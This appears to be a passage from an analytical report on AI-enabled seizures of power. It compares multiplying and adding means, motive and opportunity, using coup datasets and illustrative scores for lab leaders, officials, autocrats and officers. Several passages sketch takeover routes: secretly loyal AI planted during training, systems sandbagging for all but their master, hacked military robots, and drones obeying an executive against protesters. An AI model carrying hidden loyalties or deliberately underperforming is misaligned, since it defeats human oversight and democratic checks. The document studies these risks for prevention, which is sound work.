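None of these critics recommends adding the factors instead. Correlation and adaptive adversaries undermine a weighted sum at least as much as a product, since the sum's weights stay fixed whatever the adversary does. The National Research Council did describe one practice that resembles letting one factor make up for another. For some grants, the Federal Emergency Management Agency cut the weight on threat from 0.20 to 0.10, so that priorities would depend less on assumptions about what terrorists would do. That is a reasonable way to decide which cities need stronger defences, because nobody has identified the people who might attack them. It would be an odd way to compare two known officials, because the comparison is largely meant to show how their motives differ.

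The compensatory view does give means a larger role. If a 10% increase in means also raises motive and opportunity by 5% each, the product of the three rises by about 21% instead of 10%. Growth in A's capabilities could therefore matter even after A has enough to seize power, because it could also raise A's motive and opportunity scores.

Feedback could make the effect larger still, in a way that a single set of scores would not capture. Forethought suggests that secretly loyal AI systems could deliberately perform badly for everyone except the person they serve, which would widen that person's advantage. If each new generation of such systems raised A's opportunity by half, two generations would take it from 0.30 to 0.675, just past the break-even point.

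An analyst can also count the effect of A's power twice. If the 0.1 for A's motive was already an estimate of what someone with A's power would do, raising it because A is powerful counts that power again. The increase is justified only if the analyst judged A's character without considering its position, or if A's position has since become stronger.

Even if motive depends on means, that is no reason to average rather than multiply when an actor has overwhelming means and a motive known to be close to zero, which is where the two rules really disagree. Suppose A has enormous means, and investigators find good evidence that its motive is still very low, perhaps because it has handed control of its strongest systems to an independent board that it cannot dismiss. That evidence already reflects any effect A's means have had on its motive.

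## What coup and conflict data say about multiplying or adding

Nobody has yet taken over a country with AI, but armies have attempted hundreds of coups, and political scientists have counted and classified them. If means, motive and opportunity multiply, that record should show almost no coups where one of the three was missing. If one can make up for another, it should show a fair number by armies that had the means but lacked a motive, or had a motive but lacked a good opportunity.

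### Finer's four cases

Samuel Finer's *The Man on Horseback* (1962) is a classic study of why armies interfere in politics. Finer, a British political scientist, thought the puzzle was why armies don't govern everywhere, rather than why they sometimes intervene. They are better organised than civilian bodies and hold nearly all the weapons. Since almost every army has the means to seize power, motive and opportunity must explain why only some do.

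He called motive "disposition", which covers an army's reasons for acting and the anger or confidence that turns those reasons into action. Opportunity comes from wars and domestic crises that leave a government dependent on its soldiers, and from anything that makes soldiers more popular than politicians. He then asked what happens when an army has both, one or neither.

| Disposition | Opportunity | What Finer expected | An example from his book |
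|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No intervention | None given |
| Yes | Yes | Intervention | Spain, 1923 |
| No | Yes | On the whole, no intervention | Iraq, 1952: a general made prime minister to restore order resigned two months later |
| Yes | No | Failed uprisings | Germany, 1920; Spain, 1932; Algeria, 1961 |

If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, multiplying gives 0 in every row except the second, while averaging gives 0.5 in both mixed rows. Finer's expectations are much closer to the products, but he allowed for exceptions.

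He named three ways in which an army without the disposition might still end up in power. In Pakistan in 1958, the president declared martial law, put General Ayub Khan in charge of it and handed him all powers three weeks later. In Burma the same year, the prime minister said he had invited the army chief to form a government. In Germany in 1923, an emergency article of the constitution transferred the functions of government to the defence minister, and in practice to the army's commander. Civilians handed over the power in all three cases, so they are closer to a concentration of power that the actor never planned, and they don't show enormous means making up for a missing motive.

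Finer also distrusted two of the three stories. Some Pakistanis told him or others a version in which Ayub Khan did the pressing, and Finer thought the Burmese account contained at most a small part of the truth. The Burmese general gave up office in 1960 but overthrew the civilian government in 1962. An analyst who relied on the official account and scored his motive at zero in 1958 would have underestimated the risk he posed.

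The bottom row of the table shows that people attempt coups even without an opportunity. General Sanjurjo, who led the Spanish rising of 1932, knew it would fail but felt honour-bound to go ahead. Opportunity is therefore necessary for a successful coup but not for an attempt, so a ranking of who might try would give it less weight than a ranking of who might succeed.

Finer didn't think the two factors were independent either. He wrote that an army's discovery that nobody can stop it may turn its motives into a mood for action, and that civilian mismanagement can provide the opportunity, the motive and the pretext together. If that is common, armies will tend to have both factors or neither, and the mixed cases, the only ones where the two rules disagree, will be the hardest to find.

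### Why an ordinary regression can't settle it

Finer chose his examples, so they illustrate his scheme but don't test it. Counting every coup would be a fairer test, but the usual way of analysing the counts hides the difference between multiplying and adding.

Researchers often study yes-or-no events with logistic regression. It adds the factors' effects on the logarithm of the odds, so each factor multiplies the odds by a fixed number. Suppose the odds of a coup are 1 to 99 when neither of two factors is present, and each factor multiplies the odds by 5. The probability is 1% with neither factor, 4.8% with one and 20% with both. Adding the two separate increases to the base would give 8.6%, and multiplying the two risk ratios would give 23%. So although logistic regression adds on a logarithmic scale, its effect on probabilities is much like multiplying when events are rare.

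In this model, though, lacking one factor doesn't rule an actor out. The actor only misses out on that factor's multiplier, and a large enough multiplier elsewhere can make up for it. If a third factor, overwhelming means, multiplied the odds by 25, an actor with means and opportunity but no motive would have odds of 125 to 99, or a 56% chance of seizing power. Only an infinitely large coefficient could bring the probability down to zero.

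The ranking also depends on how the researcher enters the scores. A regression that gives equal weight to the raw scores for means, motive and opportunity ranks actors by their sum, which puts Actor A ahead of Actor B by 1.3 to 1.2. The same regression on the logarithms of the scores ranks actors by their product, which puts Actor B ahead. A logistic regression that predicts coups well is therefore no evidence for either rule unless we know whether it used raw scores or logarithms.

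The problem is just as bad in reverse. If the product rule is exactly true, and the high levels of motive and opportunity are each ten times the low levels, the chance of a coup might be 0.1% when both are low, 1% when only one is high and 10% when both are high. A logistic regression would predict 9.25% when both are high if it matched the rates for the other three combinations. Even a researcher who knew those three rates exactly would need about 6,400 cases with both factors high to tell 9.25% from 10% with reasonable confidence. *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (Belkin and Schofer 2003) uses one of the larger datasets, which has 5,463 cases in all, each covering one country in one year.

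Multiplying and adding differ more sharply when a factor such as motive is truly absent, because the product is then zero. But if the regression predicts a 0.1% chance of a coup in such cases, ruling that out would take about 3,000 of them with no coups, and someone would have to establish that the motive really was zero in each one.

### The dispute over product terms

Political scientists who suspect that two factors work jointly often add a product term to the regression, an extra variable equal to one factor times the other, and check whether its coefficient differs reliably from zero. In the example where the product rule is exactly true, that coefficient would be about 0.09, against 2.3 for each factor alone, so a researcher would probably conclude that the factors don't interact. Yet each factor alone raises the chance of a coup by 0.9 percentage points, while having both raises it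 by 9.9.

Methodologists have disagreed about whether the product term is needed at all. In *Testing for Interaction in Binary Logit and Probit Models*, Berry, DeMeritt and Esarey (2010) questioned the standard practice of including one. Their argument relies on compression, the flattening of the logistic curve near 0% and 100%, where the same change in a factor moves the probability less than it does in the middle. Compression alone can make one factor's effect on the probability depend on the level of another, with no product term in the equation.

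Rainey (2016), in *Compression and Conditional Effects*, replied that researchers can safely leave out the product term only if they are right about compression. His simulations show that when they are wrong, a model without the term is biased towards finding an interaction, sometimes heavily. This matters here because the curve's shape guarantees some interaction in probabilities whenever both factors matter. Someone who fitted the model to coup data might see risk rise steeply when means and opportunity were both high and conclude that the factors multiply, when the pattern might come only from the curve's shape.

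In the same year, Berry, DeMeritt and Esarey, in *Bias and Overconfidence in Parametric Models of Interactive Processes* (2016), reported a problem for both sides. They used simulated data to test logit and many other models in cases where theory is too weak to specify the form of the relationship. Many gave 95% confidence intervals that were far too narrow, which would make researchers surer of an interaction's size than the data allowed. Coups are a partial exception, because the chain rule fixes how the probabilities of means, motive and opportunity combine. But no dataset contains those probabilities. The available data are military budgets, counts of organisations and records of past coups, and theory doesn't specify how to convert those into probabilities.

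### Tests that build in the "and"

Bear Braumoeller designed a model that can represent necessary conditions directly. Braumoeller (2004), in *Boolean logit and probit in Stata*, explains that each causal path gets its own equation and that the outcome is the product of the paths, joined by "and" or "or". If one equation gives the probability *p*<sub>1</sub> that a state is capable enough to start a dispute and another gives the probability *p*<sub>2</sub> that it is willing enough, the "and" version is

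P(dispute) = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub>.

Low willingness caps the total, as it does under the product rule. But variables within one path can still make up for one another, because each path is an ordinary logistic or probit equation.

Braumoeller's *Causal Complexity and the Study of Politics* (2003) applied the Boolean model to deterrence, where theory and case studies disagreed with statistical studies about how capabilities and willingness affect whether states start disputes. He argued that the model resolves the disagreement, which implies that the statistical studies used equations unsuited to the theory. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the two conditions central to Most and Starr's account of war, but it concerns states that start disputes with other states, not individuals who overthrow their own governments.

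Researchers using this method must also decide which variables belong to which path. A large military budget might make soldiers more capable of a coup but less inclined to attempt one. If researchers put every variable in both paths, they could hardly distinguish the effects of capability and willingness in the data.

Necessary condition analysis is a simpler test. It plots each case by how much of a condition was present and how much of the outcome occurred. If the condition is necessary, there should be no cases where the outcome is high and the condition is low. Belkin and Schofer did not use this method, but their counts allow a rough version of it. They scored each country in each year from 1960 to 2000 for structural coup risk, based on how weak civil society and the regime's legitimacy were and whether a coup had succeeded in the previous ten years.

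| Structural risk | Country-years | Coups and attempts | Country-years with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1,366 | 7 | 0.4% |
| Second quarter | 1,365 | 46 | 3.1% |
| Third quarter | 1,363 | 76 | 5.0% |
| Highest quarter | 1,369 | 198 | 12.7% |

Only 7 of the 327 coups and attempts fall in the lowest quarter of risk scores, where about 82 would fall if the scores were unrelated to coups. This is what one would expect if coups almost always required a vulnerable regime. But part of the pattern comes from how the scores were built, because Belkin and Schofer chose only components already known to go with coups. A smooth logistic curve, in which low vulnerability never rules out a coup, would also produce much the same table, since the coup rate in the lowest quarter is small but not zero.

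This index is a sum, which someone might cite in favour of adding. Belkin and Schofer put the three components on a common scale, added them and found that the total predicted coups better than a count of recent coups did. But all three components are signs of how vulnerable a regime is, so they are clues about opportunity, and the index does not measure how much anybody wanted to take power.

Testing whether motive is necessary is difficult for a different reason. Coups are deliberate, so every coup in every dataset had a willing plotter, and by definition there are no coups without motive to compare. The record could show how often people with weak motives try when their means and opportunity are excellent, but only if we also knew the motives of those who never tried.

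### Who tries and who succeeds

Jonathan Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) comes closer to this by separating attempts from successes. Its selection model, which covers countries around the world from 1961 to 2000, follows the chain rule. One equation estimates the chance of an attempt, and a second estimates the chance that the attempt succeeds, taking into account that countries with attempts are not a random sample.

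Powell studied coup-proofing, the steps rulers take to protect themselves from their own armies. One method is counterbalancing, where a ruler reduces officers' ability to carry out a coup by setting up rival forces that make it hard for any group of them to organise. Another is to give the army generous funding and equipment, which reduces officers' willingness to attempt one. Powell found that both methods deter attempts, and that characteristics of the military matter far more than economic conditions. His dissertation, *Coups and Conflict* (2012), extended the data to 2008 and also found that coup-proofing works. Powell (2017) cites several later studies with the same finding.

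Lowering either ability or willingness was enough to reduce attempts, which fits the product rule but also fits a sum, since lowering either would reduce the total too. Military spending is a better test, because Powell expected it to have opposite effects. A well-equipped army should be less inclined to attempt a coup but more likely to succeed if it does. Suppose better pay and equipment cut the chance of an attempt from 0.10 to 0.05 and raise the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6. The chance of a successful coup falls from 5% to 3%, but the average of the chances of attempt and success rises from 0.30 to 0.325. A ruler relying on the average would stop the spending even though it had made a successful coup less likely.

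Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* examines whether coup attempts succeed. It draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. Singh separates attempts by senior officers, by the middle ranks and by those at the bottom, and each type has its own probability of success. Much of his evidence comes from Ghana, which, as Lawfare notes, had ten coups or attempts between 1967 and 1981. These are useful to compare because institutions differ less between attempts in one country than between countries.

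Singh argues that soldiers join whichever side they expect to win, which counts against the idea that sheer force decides the outcome. He is challenging the received view, described in a review by Mitchell Sutton (2016), that military leaders use their hard power to overthrow their political masters. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* identifies communication and coordination among the security forces as what matters instead. An analyst scoring an officer's means should therefore ask how many other units would follow him before considering how many tanks he has.

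Singh's data can't show whether means can make up for motive, because they cover only people who had already decided to try. They can show which attempts succeed, but a ranking also needs an estimate of how likely each person is to make an attempt, and that has to come from another source. If a general's attempt had a 0.6 chance of success and a captain's had 0.4, the captain would still be the greater danger if he were more than one and a half times as likely as the general to try.

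### Proxies and missing cases

Motive is the factor that researchers measure worst. Belkin and Schofer left officers' grievances out of their index, partly because nobody can measure them across many countries. Others use proxies, which can mislead. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, an LSE master's student project covering 150 countries from 1980 to 2024, finds that rising military spending goes with higher coup risk in countries that hold rigged elections. Powell, by contrast, found that well-funded armies attempt fewer coups. The LSE project also finds, unexpectedly, that stronger judicial limits on the executive go with higher risk, and suggests that rulers in some of these countries use the courts as weapons.

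The students' best predictor is the military's influence in government, which was more than six times as important as the next one in their tests. They say the strongest predictors capture disposition and opportunity at once. That makes them good for forecasting but nearly useless for choosing between multiplying and adding. An officer who already sits in the cabinet may have the soldiers, the access and the desire to govern, and we can't tell from one number how the three combined.

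Countries without coups are also hard to interpret. When Belkin and Schofer wrote, there had been no successful coup in Syria or France for more than thirty years, but specialists thought Syria was much more at risk. Syria's rulers had kept control through patronage, rival armed forces and ethnically selected officers, while France's strong civilian institutions gave nobody a reason to plan a coup. A dataset records zero coups for both countries, which doesn't show whether motive or opportunity was missing.

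Even coup attempts can be hard to count. Powell and Thyne (2011), who built one of the standard datasets, think an earlier scholar was too optimistic in describing a coup as a sharp, clear event that is easy to date. Belkin and Schofer point out that governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. Their own count includes no coups or attempts in France from 1960 to 2000, although Finer lists the generals' rebellion in Algeria in April 1961 as a failed uprising. That rebellion, with plenty of disposition and no opportunity, is the kind of case that would help to decide whether to multiply or add.

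There are also few events to work with, since only 290 of Belkin and Schofer's 5,463 country-years had a coup or an attempt. Decades of coup studies had not settled on a standard set of causes, so *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) used extreme bounds analysis, which reruns a regression with many combinations of variables to see which results survive. Without agreement on which variables belong in the equation, researchers are unlikely to agree on whether those variables multiply.

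All of these datasets describe countries and their armies. A company executive would appear in them only as part of the background, and a president who removes the checks on his own power may not appear at all. The LSE model gave no warning before civilians stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 or Brazil's government buildings in January 2023. Its developers say that a model based on structural conditions can't detect crises driven by political rhetoric or the erosion of electoral norms.

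Every coup in the record needed more than a few supporters. AI that replaced soldiers would remove the process that Singh studied, so the historical failure rate of about one half could be far too high for a commander with obedient machines, or too low for an executive whose systems had never been tested in combat.

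## Ranking AI lab leaders, political executives and military officers under each rule

Coup datasets cover army officers fairly well, heads of government unevenly and AI executives hardly at all, so any scores comparing the three are judgements. The scores below are illustrative and describe positions, not the people who now hold them.

Actor A is an AI lab leader, and Actor B is the political executive of a democracy. The other two actors are a senior military officer in the same country and the ruler of an established autocracy that has strong AI companies of its own. For all four, the event is that within ten years they use AI far more capable than today's to gain a hold over their own country's government that no court, legislature, army or electorate can undo.

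| | Means | Motive | Opportunity | Product | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI lab leader (A) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.433 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Political executive of a democracy (B) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.060 | 0.400 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Ruler of an established autocracy | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.700 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Senior military officer | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.016 | 0.417 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

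The autocrat ranks first under the product, the mean and the minimum, so choosing between multiplying and averaging doesn't change the top spot. Of the four rules, only the maximum puts the lab leader first. With a power mean, the lab leader passes the autocrat only once the exponent reaches about 6, and few people would defend a rule that gives so much weight to the highest score.

Switching from the product to the mean leaves first place unchanged, but B drops from second to last, and A and the officer each move up one. The averages of these three are so close, though, that adding 0.1 to any one of B's scores would bring it level with A.

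B ranks second under the product only because of the motive score. If motive is left out and the other two scores are multiplied, the officer gets 0.32, A gets 0.27 and B gets 0.20, the reverse of their order under the full product. The ranking therefore depends more on the motive scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 than on anything else in the table, and the evidence for those scores is thin.

On AXRP, Davidson gave a rough history that supports scoring B above the officer: mature democracies have been fairly robust to military coups but much less so to executive coups. He mentioned Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century that was widely considered authoritarian by 2020, and Hungary, which has become more autocratic as its checks and balances have gradually eroded. But how often coups happen depends on opportunity as well as motive. Heads of government may try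 more often because it is easier for them, in which case part of the gap between 0.3 and 0.05 belongs under opportunity.

Lab leaders have no such history. The closest estimate is Davidson's 40% for the step in which some key executive decides on something egregious, a figure for key executives as a group. If five lab leaders decide independently, a 10% chance for each gives about a 40% chance that at least one does so, which matches the 0.1 in the table. The 40% also covers opportunity, so the figure for motive alone should be somewhat higher.

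### Hiding a loyalty or demanding it openly

Davidson notes that a company already has the strongest AI systems but would have to hide any loyalty it planted in them, while a president can demand loyal systems openly. The lab leader (A) therefore scores higher on means and the political executive (B) on opportunity. Davidson saw points on both sides and did not say whether a company or a president was more likely to seize power.

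The presidential route he described on AXRP needs robots but no brilliant strategy. Tension with China leads the United States to rush AI into its armed forces. The president says that military AI obviously follows the commander-in-chief, since drones have never checked whether an order was legal. Critics object that this would allow a coup, but the president has supporters and a record of punishing people who push back, so he gets his way. After that he can ignore the checks on his power a little more each year. If people protest, he can order the drones to clear them, an order human soldiers might have refused. He would probably use as little force as possible, because he benefits if people still see his rule as legitimate.

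The law might not stop a US president from commanding a robot army. Davidson thought the Constitution clearly intends to limit a president's control of the military, but its drafters did not have robots in mind. After reading it line by line, he could not be confident that it would make such an army illegal.

Exclusive access is less useful to a lab leader who has no loyal systems deployed. Davidson said its most obvious use would be to get advice on how to have such systems deployed, but the leader would then face the problem of secrecy again. Alternatively, someone could build a separate force by setting up automated factories, perhaps disguised as a military research project, and quickly producing weapons that never join the official army. Davidson said it was unclear whether this would work, because it depends on the more extreme claims about what superintelligent AI could do with a small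 amount of physical infrastructure.

Someone who doubts those claims might give A a lower score for means. If that score is 0.5 instead of 0.9, A's product falls to 0.015 and A's average to 0.300, which puts the lab leader last under both rules.

### Who may use the strongest models

Companies already decide who gets their most capable systems. Anthropic, for instance, restricts Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), a news report from 1 December, the latest version, Mythos 5.2, has reached Amazon's cloud service for the US government. Only American public sector cybersecurity teams that pass Anthropic's verification programme and meet further requirements can use it there.

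Some organisations in an earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 confirmed software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Booz Allen, a consulting firm in the pilot, said one analyst using an earlier version reviewed eight working systems, with 138 code repositories, in 12 days, and that reviews of that size used to take a larger team several months.

These figures support a high score for means, with some reservations. The participants counted the vulnerabilities themselves, and Anthropic has not published how many were serious or how many have been fixed. Finding flaws also falls far short of taking over a government. But one of Forethought's routes to a coup involves hacking military robots already in service, so whoever has the best tool for finding flaws, and can keep it from others, has part of what that route requires.

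But even with restricted access, public-sector teams that use Mythos can repair their own systems, which makes those systems harder for anyone to attack, including Anthropic. A company that kept its best model secret and used it only internally would deserve a higher score than one that shares it with vetted defenders.

Money and expertise also favour the companies. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal puts private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, against about $3.3 billion that the US government spent on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He argues that the leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could take governments by surprise. He adds that firms could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or regulation. That would give the firms leverage over small countries, but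 the event in the table is a lab leader gaining control of their own country.

Oversight mainly affects A's opportunity, and so far it is loose. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency tests advanced models under Executive Order 14409, a June order on AI cybersecurity. Companies take part voluntarily, so an executive with something to hide could decline.

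Stricter measures may be coming. In October, OpenAI told California's governor that it would support requiring effective shutdown controls and annual independent audits. In November, the state's attorney general sued the company over its testing practices. OpenAI calls the suit unfair. If compulsory audits looked for hidden loyalties and cut A's opportunity from 0.3 to 0.2, A's product would fall to 0.018, just above the officer's.

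### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic openly fought over who decides how the military may use AI. The government had used Anthropic's tools since 2024. According to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, Anthropic was the first advanced AI company with tools in agencies that do classified work.

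Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and talks broke down. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. They also told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

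Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. The California court ruled for the company on 27 August. It found the designation under the first statute invalid and an unconstitutional attempt to retaliate against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one.

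The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the California ruling against the broader restrictions still stands (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question. Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

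This suggests that a head of government can get AI without owning a lab. Davidson had said on AXRP that a handful of companies might be in a weak position to refuse the executive access to AI without guardrails. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. If four companies could supply what B wants and each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, at least one would agree about 94% of the time, so one company's refusal barely lowers B's score for means.

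That calculation assumes the companies differ in what they will accept, and they may not differ much. OpenAI published principles in July that bar the military from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Its contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast. So the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with at least one supplier that claims similar limits. But a limit in a contract only helps if the company will enforce it, and Anthropic's experience gives others a reason to hesitate.

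Seventeen former national security officials who served under both parties made a stronger version of this point in a brief supporting a rehearing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their argument that the ruling would authorise any administration "to punish any company that falls out of favor". If they are right, fewer companies will refuse next time and B's means should rise.

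Still, the outcome of the case would matter under the product rule only if it moved B's score a long way. Suppose it could put B's score for means anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. B's product would then range from 0.048 to 0.072, well above A's 0.027. Under averaging, B could be anywhere from last, at 0.367, to level with A, at 0.433.

The dispute also bears on how much leverage a company has over a military that relies on it. The Pentagon took more than seven months to remove Claude, missing its own six-month deadline. The BBC's sources said staff were still using it in late September, including in operations against Iran, and that it was part of Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said the delay showed these systems are "not just plug and play".

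Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described a smoother transition. He told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Even by his account, the military had depended on one company enough to make leaving it slow.

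Such dependence gives a company power to disrupt but little power to command. A chief executive who withdrew a model in the middle of a war would do great damage, but everyone would know who had done it. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake and said the Pentagon's first aim was to have several. Using several models weakens a company's position, because a plotter whose software ran only part of the military could not count on winning. Lowering A's opportunity score to reflect this would have the same effect as the audits, and doing both would put the lab leader at the bottom of the table under the product rule.

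### Two statutes, one with a motive test

The two rulings also apply the two sides' positions on motive to the same company. The California court held that the first statute required a bad motive and that Anthropic had shown none. The appeals court did not dispute either point, according to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe. But it read the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, as having no such requirement. Claude's ability to be a risk was enough, whatever Anthropic intended. The dissenting judge thought the second statute also required malicious intent and would have ruled for Anthropic.

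So a lack of motive rules a party out under one statute, while means alone are enough under the other. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude once it was in use. The appeals court still found sufficient means in the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes. Training is also when a developer would plant a secret loyalty. The court also cited times Claude had refused the government's requests, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

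The statute without a motive test makes sense for its purpose, because a department choosing suppliers wants to avoid accidental failures as well as deliberate ones. A model that stops working in battle is dangerous even if nobody meant it to. The statute therefore corresponds to the broader kind of event, in which an actor can end up with power without trying. It doesn't show that means alone are enough for ranking people who might deliberately seize a government.

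The case provides no evidence for anyone's score on motive. The California court found retaliation in one procurement decision, and punishing a supplier is very different from trying to rule unlawfully. A company's refusal to let the military use its AI for surveillance also doesn't show that its leader would never want power.

B's opportunity depends partly on the courts. They constrained the executive in California, six months after the first designation. In Washington, the appeals court was unwilling to intervene early. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. If judges are most reluctant to overrule the executive during a conflict, B's opportunity will be greatest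 when armies are adopting AI fastest. An analyst might score that opportunity at 0.4 in peacetime and 0.6 in wartime, and the wartime score would raise B's product to 0.090.

### A ruler who has few checks left

The autocrat scores 0.8 for opportunity because, in Davidson's view, such rulers have already completed steps towards an executive coup. He pointed out that people in China might not call the result a coup, because it would cement a system that already exists. The table's event is defined as a hold on power that nobody can undo so that it includes this case. If the event were an illegal change of ruler, the autocrat would hardly belong in the table.

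The people who can still remove an autocrat are mostly close to him. Stead and Hobbs note that heads of state have historically needed a ruling coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might mount a challenge. Company leaders have similarly needed boards and senior executives. Loyal AI could replace either group. Stead and Hobbs add that a leader's death has often brought change, and that values built into AI systems might outlast the person who chose them. An autocrat therefore has something to gain from AI even if his position looks secure.

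The 0.8 for motive rests on a similar inference. Someone who has already removed most of the limits on their power has shown more willingness to do so than a politician who has accepted them. This inference is reasonable for autocrats as a class but could be wrong for an individual, who may have inherited the system or be content to share power within a ruling party. The autocrat's motive score would have to fall to 0.15 for the autocrat's product to match B's 0.060. Under the mean, an autocrat with a motive of zero would still score 0.433, the same as the lab leader.

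Means are the autocrat's lowest score. In May 2025, China had about 15% of the world's computing performance in large AI training clusters, compared with about 75% for the United States, and Segal counts 15 notable Chinese models to 40 American ones in 2024. But these figures compare countries, and in the event in the table, an autocrat's opponents are domestic. Segal sees little question that the Communist Party commands China's technology companies, even if their interests sometimes diverge. An American president has no settled relationship of that kind with American firms. A score of 0.8 for means would be easy to defend, and would raise the autocrat's product to 0.512.

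Withholding technology might temporarily limit the means of smaller autocracies. Davidson said on AXRP that countries might well refuse to sell powerful AI to their adversaries, or might sell versions with guardrails against use in a coup. He worried that this would only delay the problem, because China would eventually develop powerful AI and sell it to autocracies that wanted it. He saw more hope in persuading others who still hold some power in such a country to act before the head of state does, though he admitted that the problem sometimes felt hopeless.

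The autocrat leads the table in probability, which doesn't account for how much harm a takeover would do. Davidson thought a coup in the United States would be especially bad because there is more good government to lose. He also argued that a dictator there might use the country's lead in AI to dominate everyone else, charging the world extortionate prices for the only powerful systems available. Competition among American companies currently pushes those prices down. Multiplying each product by the harm that would follow puts B ahead of the autocrat if B's takeover would do at least 5.4 times as much harm, and puts the lab leader ahead at about 12 times.

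### The officer's soldiers and the officer's machines

The officer's 0.8 for means is easier to justify for an army than for one individual. Nearly every army has the force to overthrow its government, as Finer pointed out, but an officer's means depend on how many other units would follow, and Davidson expects very few to in the United States. He described American military personnel as strongly opposed to breaking the law, loyal to the Constitution and confident that their colleagues feel the same. This description is the main support for the officer's very low motive. The same loyalty also reduces the officer's means, because it makes subordinates refuse to take part.

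AI could remove that second obstacle, but the military does not yet have AI that can do so. In September, officials with access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, described its limits to Vincent. One said that he could not build AI agents on it or connect it to his inbox, and that he could do in 20 minutes with a commercial model at home what took four hours on government systems. These are office tools, and the classified systems are separate, but nothing in these accounts suggests that a general could replace a battalion with AI. The 0.8 makes sense only for the second half of the ten-year period, and perhaps not even then.

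The person to worry about may be a procurement officer rather than a commander. When Filan suggested that an admiral might make his robot soldiers loyal to him, Davidson thought the people who buy the systems and set up their software were more likely to be able to do it. A procurement officer commands almost no armed force today and would score low on means in any ranking based on military rank. If autonomous weapons arrive, a person's score for means should depend on whether they can change the weapons' instructions.

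Automation might also shift power from officers to B. Suppose the law lets military robots obey the head of government directly. An officer's means might drop from 0.8 to 0.3 because fewer forces depend on officers to pass on orders, while B's means rise from 0.5 to 0.8. The officer's product would fall to 0.006 and B's would rise to 0.096, sixteen times as much. B's average would be 0.500 and the officer's 0.250. Both rules would rank B above the officer because B would no longer be behind on means.

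If officers were to keep personal command of autonomous forces instead, the officer could be more dangerous than the table suggests, because the officer's motive might rise. It is low largely because officers expect their colleagues to refuse to take part, and robots would not refuse. At a motive of 0.2, the officer's product would be 0.064, just above B's.

### Counting the members of each class

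The table ranks one person of each kind, but there are many more senior officers than heads of government. Ranking the classes by the chance that at least one member succeeds, assuming members act independently, gives a different order.

| Class | Members counted | Each member's product | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler of an established autocracy | 1 | 0.320 | 32% |
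| Senior military officers | 10 | 0.016 | 15% |
| AI lab leaders | 5 | 0.027 | 13% |
| Political executive of a democracy | 1 | 0.060 | 6% |

Officers ranked last as individuals under the product rule but rank second as a class, and B drops to last. Four officers or three lab leaders are enough to outscore B. Someone deciding which person to watch and someone deciding which profession to regulate could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same scores.

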